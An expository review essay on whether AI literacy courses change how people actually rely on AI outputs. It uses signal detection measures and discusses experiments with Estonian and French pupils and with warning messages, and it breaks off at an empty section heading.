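# Does AI Literacy Instruction Change How People Rely on AI, or Only What They Say About It?

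## What AI literacy courses are meant to change and how to measure it

AI literacy instruction is any text, lesson or course that teaches people how artificial intelligence systems work, where they fail and how to use them. It ranges from a few lines of warning on a screen to a two-hour school workshop or twenty hours of training for doctors. Some of it covers chatbots, which answer questions in ordinary prose, and some covers decision-support systems, which recommend an assessment or action (a diagnosis, a credit decision, a target) to a person who then decides. Both can produce wrong outputs that look much like right ones.

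Schools, employers, professions and armed forces pay for AI literacy instruction because they expect people who understand AI to accept its good outputs and reject its bad ones. The law can also be a reason. *AI literacy*, a guidance page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, reproduces Article 4 of the EU's AI Act as amended in July 2026. The article requires organisations that provide or deploy AI systems to support their staff's AI literacy, but not to guarantee any individual's level of it. It is hard to establish whether instruction has the hoped-for effect, because a course can change what people know, how they feel about AI, what they say they will do and what they then do, and any of these can change without the others.

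### From the lesson to the decision

Such courses are meant to change people's decisions by changing their knowledge, attitudes and intentions, roughly in that order. For instance, a lesson teaches people that chatbots sometimes invent sources, which should make them trust a chatbot's references less. They should then intend to look references up, and that intention should determine what they do when a reference appears.

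Reliance is the observable act of accepting or rejecting an AI output. Trust is an attitude, which people can report in a questionnaire without seeing any output. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. They accept that trust guides the intention to rely, but add that other factors shape the act, such as the wish to save time or reduce workload. Someone can therefore trust AI less after a course but keep accepting the same outputs because they still face the same deadlines at work.

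Some evidence links knowledge about AI to trust in it. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of ways to measure competent AI use, describes a survey of 800 Israeli adults in which people who knew more about how to interpret AI-generated information trusted generative AI less. This correlation doesn't show that teaching the knowledge would lower trust. Reported trust, in turn, only partly predicts whether people rely on AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of .425 between people's scores on a scale of trust and intentions and how often they followed an AI's recommendations, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in following. *Guided By AI* (2024) cites a finding that users who knew the task well reported more trust in an AI teammate but followed its suggestions less.

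Suppose an accountant learns on a course that chatbots produce false statements in the same fluent prose as true ones. A week later she asks a chatbot about a sales tax rule in a country she does not know, and it quickly gives her a long, fluent answer that is wrong. She knows that chatbots make mistakes, but she may not notice this one because nothing in the answer shows that it is wrong. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu report in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a synthesis of about 50 papers, that users often treat the fluency, length and speed of an output as signs of its accuracy.

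Or she may feel some doubt and mean to check, but not do it because checking takes time and she asked the chatbot to save time. According to the literature summarised in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), features that make checking easier, such as source citations, reduce reliance on wrong answers more dependably than general warnings that errors are possible. The same summary includes interventions that made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation.

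The last possibility is that she checks and still gets it wrong. Checking a tax rule takes knowledge of tax, which a course about AI does not teach. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed ten datasets on people deciding with AI advice, includes an extreme case. People had to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Unaided, they were right 51% of the time, hardly better than chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. It is hard to see how a lesson on machine learning could help those people find the AI's mistakes.

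The remedy depends on which step fails. Practice on real errors might help people notice them, while more time or better tools would help people who mean to check but don't. Someone who checks but fails needs to know more about the subject.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

When an AI output is either right or wrong and a person either accepts or rejects it, four things can happen.

| | Person accepts the output | Person rejects the output |
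|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Good decision | Under-reliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Over-reliance | Good decision |

Over-reliance is accepting an AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting one that is right. Researchers usually call avoiding both errors "appropriate reliance." *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out that in a yes-or-no task, a person can reach a correct final decision only by agreeing with correct advice or overriding incorrect advice, so counting cases of appropriate reliance is the same as counting correct answers.

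Two older terms describe tendencies that can lead to these errors. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of doing one's own checking. Some papers, including *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), treat it as a synonym for over-reliance, but it helps to distinguish them because a person without this bias can check a wrong output carefully, miss the error and accept it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject algorithmic advice even when it is good. People show it when they discount a suggestion from a machine more heavily than the same suggestion from a human.

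Some decisions are hard to classify using the table. Accepting a wrong output can be sensible. Passi and colleagues quote an example from the researchers Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld in which a person who is right 60% of the time, unsure of an answer, takes the advice of an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, and the AI happens to be wrong. This is over-reliance if judged by the outcome, even though following the advice was the right strategy. Chatbot outputs are also hard to classify because a page of text can be mostly right, so the real choice may not be between accepting and rejecting all of it.

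People can also agree with an AI without relying on it. If a doctor has already decided that a mole is harmless and the software then gives the same result, she would have reached that answer without it. Many researchers therefore now ask people for their own answer first, then show them the AI's advice and let them change their answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this two-step design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. The design makes two finer measures possible. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when their own first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep a right first answer when the AI's was wrong. About half of the 22 studies used these measures, and most of the others counted over-reliance and under-reliance across all decisions, as in the table above.

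A course that does well in a two-step test could do worse at work. Committing to an answer first may itself make people think harder about the AI's advice, and at work most people see the AI's output before they have formed their own view.

### Better judgement or more caution

A person can accept fewer wrong AI outputs by getting better at spotting them or by accepting fewer outputs overall. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as picking out a faint signal from noise, distinguishes the two. Berger and colleagues apply it to AI advice by treating a right output as the signal. Discrimination is how well a person's acceptances separate right outputs from wrong ones. Response bias is the person's general readiness to accept outputs, regardless of whether they are right.

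The calculation needs two percentages, the share of right outputs that the person accepts and the share of wrong outputs that the person accepts. A function called z converts each percentage into a position on the standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes +1, and about 16% becomes −1. The formulas, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out for a different use (measuring when language models act), are then:

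d′ = z(acceptance rate for right outputs) − z(acceptance rate for wrong outputs)

c = −½ × [z(acceptance rate for right outputs) + z(acceptance rate for wrong outputs)]

The first quantity, pronounced "d prime", measures discrimination. It is zero for someone who accepts right and wrong outputs at the same rate, and it increases as the difference between those two rates grows. The second, c, measures response bias, and is negative for someone inclined to accept outputs and positive for someone inclined to reject them.

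A test might contain 100 AI outputs, 80 right and 20 wrong. Before any course, a person accepts 72 of the right ones (90%) and 14 of the wrong ones (70%). The z values of these rates are 1.28 and 0.52, and d′ is the difference, 0.76. The person then takes one of two courses and then a similar test.

| | Before | After course A | After course B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 72 (90%) | 56 (70%) | 72 (90%) |
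| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 14 (70%) | 8 (40%) | 8 (40%) |
| d′ (discrimination) | 0.76 | 0.78 | 1.53 |
| c (response bias) | −0.90 | −0.14 | −0.51 |
| Good decisions (of 100) | 78 | 68 | 84 |

An evaluator who counted only wrong acceptances would rate the two courses equally, since both cut them from 14 to 8. But the graduate of course A also rejects 16 right outputs that he would have accepted before. His d′ has barely changed, so he is warier but no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, and he makes ten fewer correct decisions than before. The graduate of course B rejects just as many wrong outputs and still accepts every right output he accepted before.

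Someone who accepted every output without reading it would make 80 good decisions, far more than the graduate of course A and also more than the untrained person. When an AI is right four times out of five, scepticism improves on accepting everything only if people can tell fairly well which outputs are wrong.

Course A could still be useful in some settings. It prevents 6 wrong acceptances but causes 16 wrong rejections, so it does more good than harm if accepting a bad output is more than about 2.7 times as harmful as rejecting a good one. That is easy to believe for a drug dose but not for a draft email. The result also depends on how accurate the AI is. If acceptance rates stayed the same and both errors were equally harmful, course A would do more good than harm if the AI were right less than 60% of the time. An organisation could reasonably want its staff to be warier, but it should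 state that aim and count the good outputs they reject.

The measures can disagree. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong outputs is 20 percentage points before the course and 30 after course A, which looks like an improvement in discrimination. But d′ does not change, because its formula uses a bell curve to spread out percentages that bunch together near 100%. This correction relies on an assumption about how the evidence in people's heads is distributed, which may not hold. Researchers who publish both acceptance rates let readers judge for themselves. A test made up entirely of wrong outputs does not allow this, because it can show a fall in over-reliance but not whether people also accept fewer correct outputs.

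With only 20 wrong outputs, one person's d′ has a standard error of about 0.35, so even the increase from 0.76 to 1.53 could be due to chance if it were seen in just one person. Experiments avoid this problem by averaging over many people.

The evidence in Berger and colleagues suggests that people are too reluctant to accept AI advice, whereas course designers tend to assume they are too ready to accept it, like the person in the example. The ten datasets contain more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on matters from skin cancer to fake videos. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, the person adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. These rates give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, which indicate poor discrimination and a marked reluctance to accept. (These figures count only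 disagreements, so they are not comparable with those in the table.) For people like these, a course made up mostly of warnings would push in the wrong direction. The datasets in which people saw explanations of the AI's reasoning showed no clear pattern of better discrimination.

Most of those datasets come from systems that give a single classification. People may well be less stubborn with a chatbot that gives well-written arguments for its answer.

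### Asking people, testing them and watching them

Evaluations of AI courses draw on three kinds of evidence. Self-report is what people say in a questionnaire about their knowledge, confidence, trust or intentions. A knowledge test has questions with right answers. Observed reliance is what people accept and reject when shown real AI outputs. Self-reports and test scores are easier to collect than observations of reliance, but they may not be good substitutes for them.

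*How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared self-ratings with test results for 288 teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan. For the self-rating, they said how far they agreed with statements such as that they were skilled at using AI for daily tasks. For the test, they solved small problems, such as picking which of four classroom tasks suits a chatbot set to a high "temperature", which makes its output more varied. (The answer was brainstorming designs for game characters.) Correlations between parts of the self-rating and parts of the test ranged from .07 to .24. Some teachers overrated themselves, some underrated themselves, and some were about right.

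Verí pooled three studies that compared overall self-ratings with overall test scores and found a correlation of .055 (95% confidence interval −.047 to .156). All three come from one research programme and use the same family of questionnaires, so the correlation could differ elsewhere, but it would have to be much higher for a self-rating to replace a test. In one of the three, *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), scores on a new test correlated at .58 with scores on another knowledge test, but at .04 with people's beliefs about their own AI literacy.

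When a course raises people's ratings of their own AI literacy, it may have taught them something or made them more confident. Confidence is a poor guide to skill, but it is worth measuring in its own right. Researchers can ask people to estimate their own score and compare the estimate with the real one, a comparison known as metacognitive accuracy.

Some self-reports are more informative than others. Verí also describes a 13-item questionnaire by Lau and colleagues about critical thinking while using AI, including whether people verify the AI's output. People who scored higher on it were more accurate at judging whether claims were true in a fact-checking task with a GPT-based assistant. People may know their own habits better than their own competence. However, in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and about monitoring their own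 thinking predicted neither how they used a chatbot nor how well they did on the task.

A knowledge test is a step closer to behaviour than a self-rating. Students' scores on the Generative AI Literacy Test, a 20-question multiple-choice test, predicted their performance on tasks with a generative system better than their self-rated proficiency did. But a student who reads "Which of these statements by a chatbot is false?" already knows there is an error to find, while the accountant with the tax question had no such warning. People can therefore pass a test on AI errors and still miss the errors in practice. People who know little about how language models work can also catch errors because they look everything up out of habit.

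Observing people's decisions is the only direct way to measure reliance, but it has weaknesses. Researchers need to know which outputs are right, which limits most experiments to tasks with clear answers. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise, and seven simulated the AI. Participants in such studies don't risk losing a client or a patient. They also know they are being studied, which may make them more careful. Even so, counting the outputs people accept and reject measures how they rely on AI, which is what courses are meant to change. Raees and Papangelis conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

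### The four Kirkpatrick levels

People who evaluate training in companies and armed forces often sort their evidence into four levels: reaction, learning, behaviour on the job, and results for the organisation. The American management scholar Donald Kirkpatrick introduced this scheme in the 1950s. An insurance company that teaches its claims staff to summarise files with a chatbot could collect evidence at each level.

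- **Reaction** is what participants thought of the training. The staff fill in a form after the last session and say that the course was useful and that they now feel ready to use the chatbot.
- **Learning** is what they know or can do at the end. The staff read twenty summaries they have not seen before, some with invented details, and mark the ones that do not match the file.
- **Behaviour** is what they do once they are back at work. Three months later an auditor goes through a sample of real claims and counts how often staff corrected a wrong summary, and how often they discarded a good one.
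- **Results** are what the organisation gains. The company pays or refuses fewer claims in error, and the extra checking does not use up all the time that the chatbot saved.

Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. The staff may enjoy a course but learn nothing from it, or they may learn to find invented details but stop checking for them when they are busy.

The scheme also helps classify experiments on reliance. An experimenter who counts how many AI outputs people accept and reject right after a lesson is observing real decisions, which a quiz can't do. But people make those decisions in a test, so in Kirkpatrick's terms they belong to learning. A test that resembles the job comes closer to measuring behaviour. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) describes such a test, which assesses whether people outside IT can use AI tools to make decisions and solve problems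 as they would at work. According to Verí, a job-like scenario in a US Navy robotics course revealed more about applied AI literacy than general tests did. Evidence about behaviour would still have to come from the job itself, weeks or months later.

Results are the hardest to attribute to a course. If the insurer's errors decrease in the quarter after the training, the cause might be the training, a new version of the chatbot, or a manager who has started checking files. To isolate the training's effect, the company would have to choose at random which teams to train, then later compare their errors with those of the untrained teams.

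## Short lessons about AI and the acceptance of wrong answers

The most direct way to test whether a lesson changes reliance is to give it to a random half of a group and then show everyone the same AI advice. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports such an experiment with Estonian pupils in their last year of school. The lesson was a text that took about four minutes to read. Pupils who read it accepted slightly fewer of ChatGPT's wrong answers than the other pupils did, and far fewer of its right ones.

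### A four-minute text and eight puzzles

Puppart and Aru invited 72 schools, and ten took part. In October 2024, 42 pupils aged 18 or 19 completed an online questionnaire, which began with a short introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. The control group read only this introduction. The other pupils also read how ChatGPT predicts the next word, how to write a clear prompt and where the system fails. Screenshots showed real errors, including one in which ChatGPT described an Estonian statesman as an Olympic wrestler. The listed weaknesses included mathematical and logical reasoning. Pupils also read that ChatGPT sounds confident even when it is wrong, and that they should ask the same question several times, ask for the reasoning and verify facts elsewhere.

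Everyone then saw eight puzzles from the seventh- and eighth-grade level of a school mathematics competition. Under each puzzle was a screenshot of an answer from GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time. Puppart and Aru had chosen four puzzles that GPT-4o solved and four where its answer looked trustworthy at first but was wrong. For each puzzle, pupils either used GPT-4o's answer or picked one of four other answers.

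| | Control group (17 pupils) | Lesson group (19 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Gap between the two acceptance rates | 25.0 points | 14.5 points |
| Good decisions | 62.5% | 57.2% |

The difference in under-reliance was statistically significant (p = .025), but the difference in over-reliance was not. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers was smaller in the lesson group, whereas better discrimination would have widened it. Calculated from the group percentages, discrimination (d′) is 0.73 without the lesson and 0.37 with it, and response bias (c) is −0.51 without and −0.15 with it. The taught pupils were less ready to accept answers overall and no better at choosing which ones to accept.

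The test favored suspicious pupils because half of ChatGPT's advice was wrong. If ChatGPT had been right on four puzzles out of five, and pupils had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as they did in the test, the control group would have made good decisions 74% of the time and the lesson group 61%.

The pupils' own reports were more encouraging. On a four-point scale, the lesson group agreed more strongly than the control group that the text had left them better informed about how ChatGPT works (3.37 against 2.77) and how to use it wisely (3.42 against 2.77). They did not report learning significantly more about its limitations, although the text covered these at length. Puppart and Aru suggest that the pupils may already have known about them. The lesson group went on to make slightly fewer good decisions with ChatGPT than the control group, although an evaluator with only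 the questionnaire would have concluded that the lesson had taught them to use it wisely.

Rejecting a wrong answer also didn't usually lead to a right one. Across both groups, pupils rejected wrong advice 69 times and then found the correct answer in 22 of those cases (32%). Guessing among the four remaining options would have been right 25% of the time. On two of the puzzles, one about clocks and one about a faulty scale, only 3 of the 35 rejections led to the correct answer. Most of these pupils evidently couldn't solve the puzzles on their own.

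### What 36 pupils can show

The title of the Estonian paper claims more than its data support. The published means and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for the lesson's effect on over-reliance that runs from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. That range includes a drop from 56% to 35%, which would be a great success. (The paper's p-value of .236 for over-reliance is one-sided, and the usual two-sided value would be about .47.) The interval for under-reliance runs from a rise of 2 points to one of 33, so the harm could be trivial or very large.

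The narrower gap is also only weak evidence that the lesson made pupils worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The difference of 10.5 points has a standard error of roughly 12 if a pupil's two error rates are unrelated, so it could easily be chance. The lesson probably made pupils more suspicious of the answers, but nothing suggests that it helped them tell which ones were wrong.

Puppart and Aru doubt that general suspicion is the explanation. They argue that an aversion to ChatGPT should have lowered over-reliance as well. But over-reliance was 7 points lower in the lesson group, and with so few pupils, the true fall could have been as large as the 18-point fall in the acceptance of right answers.

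Their timing data also fit a general readiness to reject answers. Pupils who spent longer on wrong answers accepted fewer of them (a rank correlation of −.41 between time and over-reliance), and the researchers take this as a sign that slow thinking protects people. However, pupils who spent longer on right answers also accepted fewer of those, so slower pupils seem to have rejected more answers of both kinds. In any case, the lesson did not make pupils slower.

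The researchers excluded five pupils for reading the lesson in under 30 seconds, and a sixth for finishing the whole questionnaire in under six minutes. Only the lesson group could lose pupils for skimming the lesson, so it lost its least patient members while the control group kept most of theirs. This also weakens the random assignment. If a school hands out such a text, some pupils will skim it, as about one in five did here. The results therefore describe the effect of reading the lesson, which is probably stronger than the effect of handing it out.

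Pupils also had little chance to follow the advice they had just read. They saw a screenshot, so they could not repeat the question or ask ChatGPT to explain a step. By contrast, the French pupils whom Clerc and colleagues (2026) tested after a two-hour workshop wrote their own prompts. The Estonian experiment tests whether a short text helps people judge a finished answer, so such a text might still help them get a better answer.

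A more conclusive version of this study would need many more pupils. If the true effect were the 7-point fall seen here, and each pupil again judged four wrong answers, an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 250 pupils in each group. Some experiments on short messages about AI approach that size. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes two, with 470 and 604 participants, who watched either no video or a short one presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. In both experiments, the companion video led people to credit the models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions. The second experiment also measured reliance on the models' answers, but the effect was less clear, and the paper reports only "nuanced effects".

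### Telling people where the AI fails

Earlier experiments had given more reason for optimism. Morrill and Noetel reported in 2023 that a five-minute text about AI could reduce over-reliance. According to Puppart and Aru, who built on that work, the text also reduced under-reliance. Reducing both is a stronger result than reducing over-reliance alone, because more caution alone would have raised under-reliance. But the participants were university students, and Puppart and Aru note that earlier experiments of this kind used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from a chatbot they know.

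A machine-learning model tends to do worse on data unlike the data it learned from. A model trained on house prices in one city, for example, may be badly wrong about houses in another. In *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin found that a short text cautioning people about this weakness significantly reduced their over-reliance on models in such cases. They then tested lessons in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022). According to He, Kuiper and Gadiraju's *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a brief education session about the same weakness reduced over-reliance on the model when the data was unfamiliar.

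This kind of lesson gives people a reason to doubt some outputs more than others. Someone using the house-price model can check whether a house is similar to those the model was trained on. If it is, they can keep accepting the estimate.

The Estonian text also included a warning that ChatGPT fails at mathematics and logic, but all eight puzzles were of that kind. A pupil who remembered the warning had as much reason to doubt the four right answers as the four wrong ones. The same text might have helped pupils tell right answers from wrong ones in a test that mixed puzzles with tasks ChatGPT did well, such as translating a simple letter. In this test, it could only make pupils warier of all the answers, unless it also helped them find the mistakes.

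A lesson can therefore look good or bad depending on the test. A warning about invented references could help an office worker decide which parts of a chatbot's report to check. It would be less useful to a librarian who is checking only references that day, because the warning applies to every item on her list.

### Letting people see it fail

Feedback might work better than description because it lets people discover for themselves when the AI is wrong. He et al. tried this with 249 online participants, who answered multiple-choice logic questions first alone and then with AI advice. Everyone completed a set of six questions, then a set of four, then another set of six. By design, the AI was right on four questions in each set of six and on two in the set of four.

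Half of the participants received a tutorial during those middle four questions. After each question, they saw the correct answer beside their own choice and the AI's advice. If they had chosen wrongly, they also read why their answer was wrong and the correct one was right. The other participants answered the same four questions without feedback. The tutorial was meant to show that the AI could fail and to correct people's view of their own ability, because the researchers suspected that people who overrate themselves ignore good advice.

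On the last six questions, people who had taken the tutorial were not significantly more accurate than the others, and they did not rely on the AI more appropriately. Their reported trust in the AI did not change either. They did seem to get better at judging their own performance. Among the 87 tutorial participants who had misjudged their score on the first six questions, the average misjudgement fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14.

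He and colleagues think that the overall result was flat because it combined two opposite effects. People who had underrated themselves fell from 73% correct before the tutorial to 55% after it. When their own first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their answer 72% of the time before the tutorial but only 30% of the time after it. People who had overrated themselves rose from 46% correct to 51% and kept their right answers more often, though these gains were not significant after a correction for multiple tests. The researchers suggest that the first group learned they were better than they had thought and began to feel superior to the AI.

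That explanation doesn't fit the rest of the data well. People who felt superior to the AI should have switched to its answers less often, but this group switched about as often as before (48% of disagreements, against 47%) and gave in to wrong advice more often.

Another possible explanation is regression to the mean. On a test of only six questions, someone who guesses luckily will score higher than they expected and so count as having underrated themselves, but their luck is unlikely to last through the next six. Someone with bad luck will count as having overrated themselves and will probably improve. Both groups moved towards the overall average of 57%, and the statistical tests behind these figures compare each group only with its own earlier scores. Regression could also explain some of the improvement in self-assessment, because that analysis left out everyone who had judged their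 first score correctly.

So the experiment is poor evidence that tutorials harm people who underrate themselves. The comparison between people with and without the tutorial is sounder, because the researchers assigned them at random, and it shows no clear benefit from feedback on four questions. Four questions may be too few, because people saw the AI fail only twice during the tutorial. They could learn from this that the AI makes mistakes, but two examples are hardly enough to learn when to expect them.

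### Telling people to be careful

The shortest lessons are warnings of a sentence or two, like those chatbot companies put on their screens. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested one such warning on 400 people in the United States, along with two changes to the advice itself. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. For the logic questions, the researchers made right and wrong advice equally likely.

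One group saw plain advice. A second group saw advice that ended with a reminder to verify it. A third saw advice with highlighting on the words the model had generated with the least certainty. A fourth saw advice that gave reasons for an answer without stating it, so people had to work out which option it supported. The table covers only cases in which a person's first answer to a law school question differed from the advice.

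| Form of the advice | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| With the answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

People who saw the reminder adopted less of the wrong advice and no less of the right advice. This was the only group in which the ratio between the two rates improved significantly (p = .04). The other two changes reduced the adoption of wrong advice more, but they also seem to have reduced the adoption of right advice, though not significantly. The reminder also had a small effect on confidence. People who saw it gained less confidence from adopting wrong advice than from adopting right advice, which was not true of any other group on these questions.

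It would be surprising if one sentence made people so much better at judging logical arguments. Bo and colleagues made several comparisons without correcting for their number, so one p-value of .04 is fairly weak evidence. The groups did not differ significantly in how many law school questions they finally got right. The result also did not carry over to the jars. If adopting advice means moving more than halfway towards it, the reminder lowered adoption of helpful advice from 80% to 74% and of unhelpful advice from 61% to 53%. Neither change was significant, and together they look more like slight wariness than better judgement.

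A German experiment gives a less favourable picture of warnings. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had 131 people classify 216 images, first alone and, in a later session, with what they believed was AI advice. Some sorted geometric shapes into two types by rules they had to work out from examples, while others separated photographs from AI-generated pictures. The advice came from a program that gave correct labels about 90% of the time at first, fell in steps to 45%, and then returned to 90%.

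Before the second session, all participants learned that the AI was very good at the task but could make errors. Half also read that some errors might be obvious to humans, that intuition was a useful guide to the rest, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. This group accepted 85.1% of the AI's correct labels and 44.2% of its wrong ones, compared with 85.9% and 46.0% for the others. The acceptance data were about 14 times as likely if the extra instruction had no effect as if it had one.

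In their discussion, Peters and Scharlau describe no change in performance from the instruction, with a small tendency towards worse performance. This fits their numbers better than their abstract, which states that the instruction made performance worse. They measured performance with a d′ for sorting the images (telling real faces from fake ones, for instance), rather than for accepting and rejecting advice. AI advice raised this d′ by 0.85 in the sceptical group and 0.89 in the other. The sceptical group benefited a little less from correct labels and was hurt about as much by wrong ones. In three of the four versions of the experiment, the instruction made no difference or had a slightly negative effect.

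Participants' reported trust changed differently from their decisions. The paper is inconsistent about what happened to trust when the AI got worse, reporting a fall in the discussion and a rise in the abstract. Either way, reported trust did not return to its earlier level after the AI recovered, while people's performance with the advice did. A trainer who had asked only about trust would have expected a lasting change in how people used the AI.

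Peters and Scharlau suggest that a warning works better if people keep seeing it. The American reminder was attached to every piece of advice, while the German instruction came once, before 216 decisions. They cite a 2024 study by Metzger and colleagues in which a disclaimer shown before a chatbot conversation also failed to change how people regarded the chatbot's output. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because the Estonian pupils read their text only minutes before judging eight answers. Bo and colleagues also expect users to stop noticing a permanent reminder, as people do with alarms that sound too often.

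### Whether people can check the advice

How well people tell right advice from wrong may depend more on their ability at the task than on what they have learned about AI. Peters and Scharlau's participants had already classified 216 images on their own and could often judge a label for themselves. Even without the sceptical instruction, they accepted right labels 40 percentage points more often than wrong ones. On the law school questions that Bo and colleagues used, people's first answers were right 36% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Those given plain advice accepted it only 10 points more often when it was right than when it was wrong. In the Estonian control group, where many pupils could not solve the puzzles, the gap was 25 points. The comparison is rough because Bo and colleagues left out cases in which people already agreed with the advice, which makes their gap look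 smaller. But we would expect this order if people mostly judge advice by comparing it with what they can work out themselves.

If that is right, lessons about AI should help most when people can check an answer but usually don't. People who can't check can respond to a general warning only by rejecting more answers.

The form of the advice matters too. A simulated classifier that gives only a label offers nothing to inspect, whereas a chatbot usually gives reasons, which can persuade people but can also expose its mistakes. One Estonian puzzle gave the ages of four girls as 3, 8, 12 and 14, but ChatGPT's solution listed one of them as 6, and 21 of the 36 pupils accepted the answer. In another puzzle, ChatGPT's working included an object weighing minus 200 grams, and 19 pupils accepted the answer.

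Anyone can see that something has gone wrong there by reading the working and comparing its numbers with the question, without solving either puzzle or knowing how a language model works. The text by Puppart and Aru advised pupils to ask ChatGPT for its reasoning and check it for flaws, but it gave them no practice in doing so.

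## A two-hour school workshop that changed behaviour more than attitudes

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc and colleagues ran a two-hour workshop that gave French pupils the practice missing from the Estonian text, then tested them two days later. Pupils who took the workshop questioned the chatbot more and wrote slightly better answers than those who didn't, but their opinions of AI hardly changed.

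### Pupils who ignored their own doubts

The exercises came from an earlier study that included no teaching. In *The Illusion of Understanding*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) gave 63 French pupils aged 14 or 15 six science problems to solve with ChatGPT. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which either included the context ChatGPT needed or left it out. If the problem were to explain why a steel ship floats while a steel nail sinks, a prompt without that context might be "Why do things float?"

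The pupils were poor judges of both prompts and answers. They barely distinguished good prompts from vague ones (an average d′ of 0.19), and they rated 71% of ChatGPT's poor answers as at least partly useful, against 76% of its good ones. They also often failed to act on their doubts. When they judged a prompt to be bad, they used it anyway 76% of the time. When they correctly rated an answer as unsatisfactory, they asked a follow-up question only 32% of the time.

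Teaching these pupils to recognise bad prompts would have achieved little if they had kept using them. Abdelghani and colleagues therefore called for lessons that explain how a chatbot works and also train pupils to manage an exchange with one.

### Two hours of practice and six exercises

The workshop first covered how language models produce text and why they fail. Pupils learned that chatbots invent facts, reproduce biases and tend to agree with the user. They then practised on topics that were not in the test. They predicted how the chatbot would answer a question, sent it, judged the reply and revised the question. The instructors taught them to give the chatbot context, ask for step-by-step explanations, follow up on whatever was missing, and check that the answer was plausible and consistent. Slides by Oudeyer (2025), who co-supervised the study, also list a video, a quiz and an exercise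 in which groups of two or three rewrote prompts.

The test involved 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at one middle school, of whom 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not. Each had 90 minutes for six science exercises. Three came with a well-specified suggested prompt and three with an underspecified one, but the researchers did not tell pupils this. Pupils could use the suggested prompt or write their own, then continue the conversation as long as they liked. They rated the chatbot's replies and wrote a final answer in their own words. GPT-4o marked the answers, after the researchers had compared a sample of its marks with human marks.

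| | Taught pupils | Untaught pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompts accepted | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Well-specified prompts accepted | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Follow-up questions after accepting an underspecified prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Discrimination between prompts (d′) | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Final score (out of 20) | 11.38 | 10.29 |

Pupils who took the workshop accepted fewer prompts of both kinds, by 15 percentage points for the bad prompts but only 5 for the good ones. The Estonian text had the opposite pattern, with acceptance falling more for right answers than for wrong ones.

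The clearest change was in follow-up questions, which taught pupils were about twice as likely as untaught pupils to ask the chatbot after accepting an underspecified prompt. Pupils in both groups were more likely to call an answer correct if it came from a well-specified prompt, but this association was stronger among taught pupils, whose odds ratio was 2.52 times as large (p = .012).

The effect on final answers was small, at 1.09 points, which is less than a pupil would gain by turning one wrong answer into a partly right one. A rank-based test gives p = .040, but a 95% confidence interval calculated from the means and standard deviations runs from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 2.4. Both groups got only a little over half marks, even though the chatbot could have helped them with every exercise.

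Pupils' questions do seem to have improved. Taught pupils' answers were about 5 points better on the 20-point scale when they followed up after a vague prompt, whereas untaught pupils' answers were no better. If this link existed only because diligent pupils ask more questions and write better answers, it should have appeared in both groups. Untaught pupils also scored lower when they replaced a well-specified prompt, but taught pupils did not. In the earlier study by Abdelghani and colleagues, prompts that pupils wrote themselves led to a good answer only 39% of the time, compared with 84% for good suggestions and 31% for vague ones. An untaught pupil who rejects a prompt is therefore likely to replace it with a poor one.

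### Different behaviour, similar opinions

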